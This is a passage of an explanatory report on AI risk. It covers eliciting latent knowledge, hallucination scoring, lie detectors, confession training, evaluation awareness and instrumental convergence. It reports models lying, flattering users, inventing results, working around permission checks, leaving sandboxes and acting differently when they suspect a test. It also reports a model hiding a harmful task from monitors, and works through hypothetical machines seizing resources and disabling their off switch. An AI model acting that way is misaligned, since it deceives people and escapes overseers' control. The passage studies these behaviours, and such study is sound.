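Christiano and colleagues considered ways of getting such labels. A trusted person could run the vault herself, secretly tamper with the camera and label the scene with what she did. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find and exploit. A reporter that checks for all hundred gets full marks in training but fails when the vault's AI uses a trick that nobody knows about, such as corrupting the computer's memory through some obscure property of transistors. AI assistants could teach people more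 physics so that they could label more tricks. But explaining a piece of knowledge to people might take far more computing power than the predictor needed to learn it, possibly more than developers have.

Training could also favour the simpler reporter, but this might select the human simulator. The direct translator seems simpler, because the predictor has already located the diamond and only the translation is missing, while the human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole train of thought. But a predictor might track the room atom by atom, with nothing in it that corresponds neatly to "the diamond". Translation could then be more complicated than simulating a person.

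The Alignment Research Center also held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of worlds, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The video is the same in both, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both. Developers could therefore penalise the human simulator by rewarding reporters that give different answers in the two worlds. However, a reporter can give different answers without either being right.

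The general problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is to find a training method that gets a system to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot observe, however training has shaped its inner workings. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe a possible world in which it failed. But they also found it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the predictor knows may be the most natural way to answer. A critic could therefore accept their whole analysis and still expect honest reporters in practice.

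Better feedback can't entirely remove the worry. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that predicts the trainers' verdicts can be equally good at earning rewards, so a method based only on performance has no basis for choosing between them. The paper gives the example of an AI weather reporter that sees readings for temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about sunshine. Nobody measures the sunshine, so the trainers' rewards cannot depend on it directly.

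The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not estimate how often training would produce the wrong system, and it does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. The Alignment Research Center has itself pursued such methods. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out an approach for distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that someone will tamper with the cameras.

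### Scores that reward guessing

The photograph causes trouble because the judges cannot see behind it, but training can also go wrong when the judges know every answer, if they choose a bad scoring rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that bad scoring rules are one reason language models make things up. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

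The problem starts in pre-training. A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur throughout its training text, but no pattern will tell it the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues connect this to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that, approximately,

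$$\text{rate of errors in generated text} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{rate of errors in sorting}$$

For arbitrary facts, the share of answers a model makes up after pre-training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should make up at least 20% of the birthdays it gives. This holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. It does not apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and post-training can reduce the errors.

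Whether post-training does reduce them depends partly on the score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model that is 5% sure of an answer expects 0.05 points from giving it and nothing from admitting ignorance. Guessing always pays. Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. For a model whose confidence in its answer is $p$, the expected score from answering is

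$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. A developer who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$ should therefore set the penalty at

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should say it doesn't know. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer.

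Few of the tests that developers compete on work this way. Of ten influential ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect on rankings can be large. It compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, o4-mini would average −2.10 and GPT-5-mini −0.46, both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

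Kalai and colleagues then tested a safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% in Gemini's case. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers penalised errors and stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved all four models' scores.

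However, the models were still overconfident after being told the rule. Without the safeguard, all four averaged less than zero under the equivalent of a penalty of 3, so they would have done better to decline every question. Guessing too often after being told the penalty for a mistake is a bug, whereas guessing under an accuracy-only score is a design fault, because the model does what the score rewards.

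A wrong guess may only be a nuisance, as when a model invents a meaning for an acronym, but an invented load limit for a lift could kill people. These failures could do a great deal of damage if people relied on models for enough decisions. But they don't involve a system working towards a harmful outcome, so they don't closely resemble the catastrophe stories.

Better scoring does not solve the problem of the vault either, because someone still has to decide which answers are wrong. If that judge is mistaken, a penalty meant to discourage guessing also takes more points away from a model that contradicts the judge. Suppose the developers use the penalty of 3 and the photograph fools the viewer. The direct translator answers "No" and loses 3 points, while the human simulator answers "Yes" and gains 1. The human simulator finishes 4 points ahead, compared with 1 point ahead if there were no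 penalty.

### Catching a model that says what it does not believe

When a model guesses, it often doesn't have the answer, whereas the MASK benchmark, described earlier, tests models that have the answer but also have a reason to say something else. In the main comparison by Ren and colleagues, no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. The other cases included lies, evasions, and cases in which the model had no consistent belief. The benchmark counts only outright false statements as lies, so misleading people by omission does not raise a model's lying rate.

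Ren and colleagues also tried putting an instruction to respond honestly and truthfully in front of the prompts that pressured models to lie. This raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points for Llama-2-13B, two small models that were already old. Adjusting the models' internal representations raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. Neither method came close to eliminating the lies.

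Misunderstanding probably does not explain most of these lies. In a separate test, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases, so it could usually recognise its own lies. The models seem to have understood which answer honesty required and given a different one because the rest of the prompt called for it. This is a design fault if training rewarded them more for following the rest of the prompt than for being honest, and a bug if it did not.

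MASK relies on a model answering honestly when it isn't under pressure, but a model that has learned to hide something may also lie in response to neutral questions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether lie detectors could help with such models.

Cooney and colleagues first had to make sure that their test models were lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may say it by reflex. They looked at seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide things, and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. So they trained 13 new models whose written reasoning revealed a hidden belief. One believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates the user's sentences into French, but when the user asks directly,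 it denies having any information about the user's gender.

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. One was a language model that read the test model's reasoning. Another used the probabilities the test model gave to "yes" and "no" in reply to follow-up questions. The other two were *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. The researchers first tried the detectors on 31 models that they had prompted to lie about trivia. All four tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging given the fear that such models will be harder to catch.

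The detectors did much worse on models trained to lie. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's success rates on lies and on honest answers, so random guessing scores 0.5. Typical scores for the three detectors that did not read the models' reasoning fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. A model whose written reasoning did not reveal its belief would be harder to catch.

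Kretschmar and colleagues had already found in *Liars' Bench* (2025) that two of these kinds of detector often did little better than chance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and the share of lies it caught fell to 73.2%. They conclude that today's detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among many, but can't justify a confident claim about what a model believes. This is disappointing for ELK, because methods that look inside a model are the main way around the theorem of Friedl and colleagues.

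### Rewarding confessions

Developers can also reward honesty. In ordinary training, a model that admits to taking forbidden shortcuts risks losing the reward for the task, so it may learn not to admit them. OpenAI tried to remove this incentive with a method called *confessions*, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) described as a proof of concept.

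ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how researchers trained GPT-5 by reinforcement learning on a range of tasks. A quarter of the time, they had it do the task and then report whether it had broken OpenAI's safety policy, and they trained it on the report instead of the task. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers, who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a model that turns itself in gets a reward for doing so and also keeps whatever it earned by misbehaving. If a shortcut earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another, the model ends up with 2 points if it confesses and 1 if it lies about the shortcut.

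*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the confessions missed few instances of misbehaviour. It also discusses work by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to admit to hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which nobody had trained them to do. This is some of the best evidence that honesty learned on easy questions may carry over to harder ones. However, the researchers had to know the hidden objectives to score the tests, so the results are weaker evidence about objectives that nobody suspects.

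Training the same model to do tasks and to confess could make it worse at the tasks. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting an honest "persona" into a small set of additional weights. Developers switch these weights off while the main model works and on when they want a report, so training the persona cannot change how the main model behaves.

All these methods still need some way to tell whether a report is honest. A model that confesses only what a judge would discover gets the same score as one that confesses everything, which is the same problem as the human simulator. But the problem may be milder here than in the vault example, because judges can often check a confession against a record of what the model did, such as which files it changed. This is much easier than checking a claim about physics that no human understands. OpenAI's researchers expect models to learn to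 confess as honestly as they can, but rightly present this as a hypothesis.

An honest confession can also leave out a serious problem, because a model can report only the violations it recognises. If the system that dismantled the engineer's bridge had no rule against doing so, it could truthfully report that it had broken no rules. To get a useful warning, she would have to ask the system, before it started, what it planned to do to the bridge.

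## Whether testing would catch the fault first

The engineer could also test the system on a disused footbridge before using it on the road bridge. Critics of the catastrophe stories rely heavily on trials like this. They argue that developers try a system where mistakes do little harm, fix whatever goes wrong, and only then trust it with more, so a fault serious enough to cause a catastrophe would show up long before the system could cause one.

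### Why critics expect to catch it

A reader who commented on Bensinger's essay gave a general argument for this view, in five steps:

1. To build a system with certain abilities, people have to succeed in making it do what they intend.
2. One of those abilities is detecting and preventing errors.
3. A system that is no better than humans at preventing errors does not threaten humanity's existence.
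4. People can't build a system that is better than humans at preventing errors unless they first become dramatically better at it themselves.
5. People who had become that good at preventing errors would not build a threat to humanity's existence by mistake.

The commenter also contrasted the machine in the doomsday stories with ordinary software. A broken program crashes or freezes, and a self-driving car that can't handle a situation usually stops or crashes. The machine in the stories fails only at doing what its makers intended and does everything else superhumanly well, including deceiving them.

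*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the more practical argument that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system without common sense would never get that far. After discussing the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes over the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips, the essay considers a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible." If the robot took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

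Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a system that behaves well in tests but does harm once it has enough power. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers can look inside the system, use other AI systems to detect deception, and strengthen whatever a deceptive system might attack.

The five-step argument is weak where it claims that people must first become better at preventing errors themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a counterexample while making a different point. Given little more than a description of the game, the chess program AlphaZero learned to play better than any human by playing against itself. Its developers did not have to become the world's best chess players first. A system might learn to prevent errors in a similar way.

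The argument also treats a bad goal like any other error, much as Loosemore's does. A machine can't be dangerous until developers have removed the errors in its planning, but it can be dangerous while its goal is still wrong. The argument is therefore better at ruling out bugs than design faults.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI already has access to consequential decisions. The US armed forces use it widely, and many people let it answer their messages without checking what it writes. These examples don't show that anyone skipped the earlier tests, so they weaken the argument less than they seem to. The reply also points out that a system that rarely errs can still be dangerous, because one failure could be enough. This objection is harder to answer, and its strength depends on how many failures a clean test record can rule out.

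### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of all uses, and it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. If a given value of $p$ would make this probability less than 5%, testers can rule that value out with 95% confidence. The highest value they cannot rule out is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

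After 10,000 passes, the failure rate is therefore below about 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. With that many users, 100 million uses a day would be only 1.4 per person per week.

The figure of 30,000 failures a day is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But testers would need 300 million passes to bring the limit down to one a day. In practice they can do better than the formula suggests, because they can look for the situations most likely to cause trouble instead of picking cases at random. A clean record against people trying to break a system is stronger evidence than a clean record on random cases.

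Random tests are very good at finding common faults. A fault that appears once in a thousand uses has less than a one-in-20,000 chance of getting through 10,000 tests unnoticed. A fault that appears once in a million uses has a 99% chance of getting through, and at 100 million uses a day it would then occur about 100 times a day. Those failures would be a nuisance if each were a rude answer, but a disaster if each made a bridge collapse.

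Rates this low do occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored during internal use, for example by starting helper programs with their permission checks switched off. A fault with a rate of exactly 0.01% would have a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 random tests. Anthropic found this fault by monitoring real work before the public release, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect trust to grow.

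The 3/n limit holds only if the tests resemble real use, the fault already appears at the level of ability the testers examine, and the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### When the tests differ from real use

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a system that passed its tests and then failed. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Old records included those prescriptions, but a doctor who still needs a prediction hasn't yet prescribed the antibiotics.

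Testing the tool on a million old records instead of 10,000 would have shrunk the 3/n limit a hundredfold, but the tool would have done just as badly in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why people adopt complex models slowly when the stakes are high. But it also counts against their argument about the paperclip robot, because hospitals were already using the tool on seriously ill patients when it failed.

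On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

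Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety, had experts try the model by hand, and gave it to a small number of users. The scores were generally good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the good results and decided to release the model.

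The sycophancy was a design fault by this report's definitions, and the trial with users could hardly have exposed it, because the trial measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. Training favoured answers that users liked, and the trial checked whether users liked the answers, so a flattering model does well at both. The only people who noticed anything wrong before release were judging the model by some other standard. Similarly, a photograph that fools the vault's viewers when they label training scenes will fool them again when they test the reporter.

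A third case involved instructions about candour given to Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Late on 7 July 2025, an update to the software around Grok accidentally restored some old instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

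Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the investigation. The company experimented with Grok's instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines. Grok had been told to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. The old instructions also described Grok as a "truth seeking AI", but xAI did not list that line as a cause.

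If that account is right, Grok did not misread its instructions. They were to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and it did so even when extremists had written them. A bug in xAI's software restored the instructions, but the harm came from Grok following them, so the fault was in their design.

There is some doubt about xAI's account. PolitiFact notes that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the preceding weekend, telling it to treat media viewpoints as biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The Decoder called xAI's explanation a flimsy excuse and pointed out that outsiders can see little of how the company controls the model. The revised instructions it lists still allow politically incorrect claims, but only if empirical evidence supports them.

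Any tests Grok had passed before that evening used different instructions. A clean record applies only to the system that was tested, so changing the instructions resets $n$ to zero unless testers have good reason to think the change makes no difference. Developers make such changes often. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the sycophancy problem became known.

Critics can point out that both companies repaired the damage quickly. OpenAI recognised its mistake within two days of completing the rollout and began restoring the old version the next day. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. xAI removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions. This is much like the shutdown and redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor predict for the paperclip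 robot.

But both companies made these repairs after the public had started using the product. That is acceptable if the early failures are small and people can undo them. OpenAI took about 24 hours to bring back the old GPT-4o, but it could not undo whatever users had done on the bad version's advice. If the first visible failure is a collapsed bridge, restoring an older model will not undo the damage. Tests can also cause harm themselves, as a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

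### Faults that need more ability to appear

The weak AI in Yudkowsky's story about smiling faces pleases people because it has no other way to get smiles, so it would pass every test its makers gave it. The bridge system could pass for the same reason. Suppose the engineer tests it on a thousand bridges before anyone connects it to the maintenance robots. Without the robots, its best plan is the ultrasound scan, so it scans every bridge and damages none. Once someone connects the robots, the system pulls out the bolts because that is now the surer way to give a true answer.

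Nothing inside the system has changed. The thousand tests didn't show how it would choose between the scan and the bolts, because it never faced that choice in any of them.

The obvious remedy is to retest the system in a harmless setting whenever it gains a new tool or ability. This works well when abilities grow in small steps, because a fault is likely to appear in a mild form first. If a robot can loosen only one bolt, the engineer will have plenty of warning. Retesting works less well when a single step makes a harmless system dangerous. It also depends on what the system learns from correction. If the engineer penalises the robot each time she sees it remove a bolt, it may learn not to remove bolts, or it may learn only not to remove them where she can see.

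### Systems that can recognise a test

A system can only behave differently in tests if it can tell them from real use, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

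These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted or acts on its conclusions. They also depend on the models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has yet checked.

Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this model, which Anthropic released in 2025, showed this awareness about 13% of the time, by calling out the testers or refusing to answer. It told one automated tester, "I think you're testing me". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one frontier model because it mentioned tests so often.

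Counting such remarks probably misses much of the models' awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish test questions from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would. Some of the signal may reflect only the difference in style between an exam question and a chat, rather than a belief that the model is being tested. But when the researchers artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models talked about tests more, so the signal has at least some connection with awareness.

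The argument about testing depends mostly on whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to respond to artificial scenarios. According to Transformer, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Its good test results were therefore partly genuine and partly an effect of the tests. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even if that is right, the results are weaker evidence of how the model will behave when no test reminds it of them.

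The size of the effect varies from study to study. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in simulation. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, the model acted unsafely in 24% of cases, against 39% otherwise. If a model like this suspected a fifth of its tests, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36%, close to the true 39%. If it suspected all of them, they would measure 24%, well below the true rate. The comparison does not prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests. In one case, a model wrote that it was probably in a test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then decided that the testers wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

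*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other mixed results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing mentions of being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight models, which anyone can download, and saw small effects at most.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to deal with deception partly by looking inside the system, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.1 with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English descriptions. In one test, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well and repeatedly steered the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions of the model's activity were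 about scores and graders. In a coding session, an early version of the model wrote that one of its programs had won decisively "in my runs", though it had run nothing. The tool's descriptions indicated that it was inventing the result.

Anthropic also found cases in which the model internally treated a situation as fake and then took an unauthorised action. This could do harm if the model mistook a real situation for a fake one. The company did not regard any of these findings as a sign of serious misalignment. It also checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities and found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

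These results give some support to the claim that deception is an engineering problem, because engineers found things that the model had not said. But that doesn't mean the problem has been solved, and the lie detectors described earlier did much worse on models that researchers had trained to lie. In other tests, Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful task in secret while doing an innocent one. The model succeeded without being detected in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor had access to its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor did not. These figures measure the model's ability to hide a harmful task when instructed to, so they don't show whether it would choose to do so, but they do show that a monitor would miss some attempts.

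Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. To make its tests more realistic, Anthropic now builds some scenarios from records of real work inside the company, but it does not rely on realism alone.

Testing would almost certainly catch the paperclip robot. Its fault is frequent and easy to see, and it would steal on its first trip, when only a box of paperclips would be lost. Testing could miss a robot that steals once in a million trips, or one whose testers reward speed and never ask for a receipt. It could also miss a robot that understands theft is wrong but has learned to steal only in shops without cameras. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about common sense does not apply to that last robot, because it is not taking its instructions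 too literally. Whether testing would catch it depends on whether their argument about detecting deception is right.

Recent results for Anthropic's models show how hard it can be to tell whether a fault has been fixed or only hidden. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes about 1,800 test tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks were impossible without leaving it. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%. This is a large improvement in a known, measurable fault. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real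 use harder to predict. The drop could come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

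## How a correct goal of finding the answer can lead to extreme plans

The system pulled the bolts out of the engineer's bridge to raise its chance of a true answer from 98% to 99.9%. The best-known version of this argument uses a question in pure mathematics, where it is less obvious how anyone could get hurt. In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line.

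Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search for proofs more efficiently, according to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016). Bostrom told a larger version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that version, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and the AI turns the solar system into "computronium" to get as much computing power as possible (recounted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

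The machine in this story interprets its instruction correctly. Its model of the world includes what the hypothesis is and what counts as a proof. It can also include the facts that people live on the Earth and that whoever asked the question did not want to die for the answer. The machine cannot make its answer correct by changing the facts, as it might with a question about something it can influence, because no plan affects whether the hypothesis is true. It achieves its goal of a correct answer, which is what the person asked for, but its design is at fault because it gives no weight to anything else.

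### What a small gain in certainty is worth

Suppose the machine's score is the probability that its final answer is correct. If it uses only the computers its owners have given it, the probability is 0.99. If it also takes over every other computer it can reach and uses them to look for mistakes, the probability is 0.9999. The gain from the takeover is

$$0.9999 - 0.99 = 0.0099$$

A maximiser chooses the takeover even if it raises the chance of a correct answer by only a billionth. It would still choose it after finding a proof, because its memory may have failed or the program that checked the proof may have a flaw, and more computers can always make such errors a little less likely.

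Now let $c$ be the harm a plan does to other people, and let $\lambda$ be the weight the machine gives to that harm. The score becomes

$$\text{score} = P(\text{correct}) - \lambda c$$

If the ordinary plan harms nobody, the takeover scores higher than the ordinary plan only if $0.0099 > \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight the machine gives to harm and $c$ is the amount of harm the takeover does. If the takeover does one unit of harm, any weight above 0.0099 keeps the machine on its own computers. With a weight of 0.005, the machine would count the harm as a loss but still choose the takeover.

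Because the score is a probability, a plan can gain at most 1, so any plan with a penalty $\lambda c$ above 1 loses more than it gains. A machine that scores a point for every paperclip has no limit on its score, and enough paperclips can outweigh any fixed penalty. The limit makes a goal of answering one question easier to contain than many others, provided that $c$ measures the right thing. If the developers define harm as electricity used, a plan that kills people without using much electricity receives almost no penalty.

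The machine also gains more from a takeover when the question is harder. A machine asked to add two and two would gain almost nothing. But if the machine has only a 0.01 chance of settling the hypothesis with its own computers, and the takeover would still raise that chance to 0.9999, the gain is 0.9899. That is a hundred times the earlier gain, so the weight on harm has to be a hundred times as large to outweigh it.

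### The off switch

The same sum gives the machine a reason to stay on. Suppose the search takes a year, and there is a 5% chance that the owners will switch the machine off before it finishes, perhaps because they need the computers for something else. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405. Disabling the switch brings it back to 0.99, a gain of 0.0495, so the machine disables the switch if

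$$0.0495 > \lambda c$$

where $c$ is now the harm done by disabling a switch. With these invented numbers, the machine gains five times as much by protecting itself from shutdown as by taking over other computers. The harm may also look much smaller. Nobody gets hurt on the day a machine disables its off switch, and a measure of harm that counted only injuries and damage would put $c$ at zero.

Bostrom points out that even an agent that places no value on its own survival would, in many conditions, have reason to survive so that it could pursue its other goals. The Riemann machine would lose that reason once it had given its answer, unless it could still raise its score by checking that answer.

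### The same few means for many ends

These calculations don't depend on the Riemann hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a system told to cure cancer, which might kidnap people to use as test subjects or harm the natural world by spreading robotic laboratories. Getting more computers and disabling its off switch would help that system too.

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have "basic AI drives", including tendencies to keep themselves running, keep their current goals and gather resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom restated this in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoided the word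 "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower has to resist, and most people have good reason to file a tax return without having a drive to do it.

A machine whose goal is to settle the hypothesis can predict that it will be less likely to do so if its owners give it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers keeping goals more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and so needn't protect any particular machine. He also gives exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it, or drop part of a goal that is unlikely to be worth the space it takes up in memory.

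Benson-Tilsen and Soares think we might foresee that a powerful system would gather resources even if we couldn't foresee its particular plans. They use a comparison to chess to answer the many people who say nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Someone who plays a far stronger program can't predict its next move, but can predict who will win.

### A mathematical model

Until then, these arguments had been informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to show exactly which assumptions lead to the conclusion, so they built a simple model of an agent in a universe of $n$ separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Actions can use up or produce resources, and some actions require certain resources. Resources can include technology as well as matter and energy.

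When the agent stops, each region $i$ is in some final state $s_i$, and the agent adds up how much it values each of them:

$$U = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n)$$

The agent then picks the feasible plan with the highest total. A plan is feasible if the agent has the resources for every step when it needs them. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if it gives that region the same value whatever the region's state.

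The other important idea is a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start but doesn't permanently use them up, and that produces something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate at least as much.

Suppose the Riemann machine's universe has two regions, a computing centre and a town. The machine scores an outcome 1 if the centre ends up holding a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever happens to the town. It has a plan that leaves the town alone, but it could also cover the town with solar panels using only materials the plan leaves spare. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that adding this kind of action to a plan never lowers the plan's score.

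This shows only that the machine loses nothing by taking the town. If the extra power makes a better search possible, every plan that leaves the town alone is worse than the best one available, so the machine takes the town. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, under very general assumptions, such agents tend to seize all available resources. They add that a region may be unsafe even if the agent values the people in it. In the two-region example, a machine that valued an inhabited town at 0.005 would still give it up for a gain of 0.0099 at the computing centre.

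They use the model to answer several earlier critics. Some had argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. In the model, an agent trades and cooperates only when this brings in more resources than taking them by force or other means. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, an agent has no reason to leave a region alone unless it values what is there.

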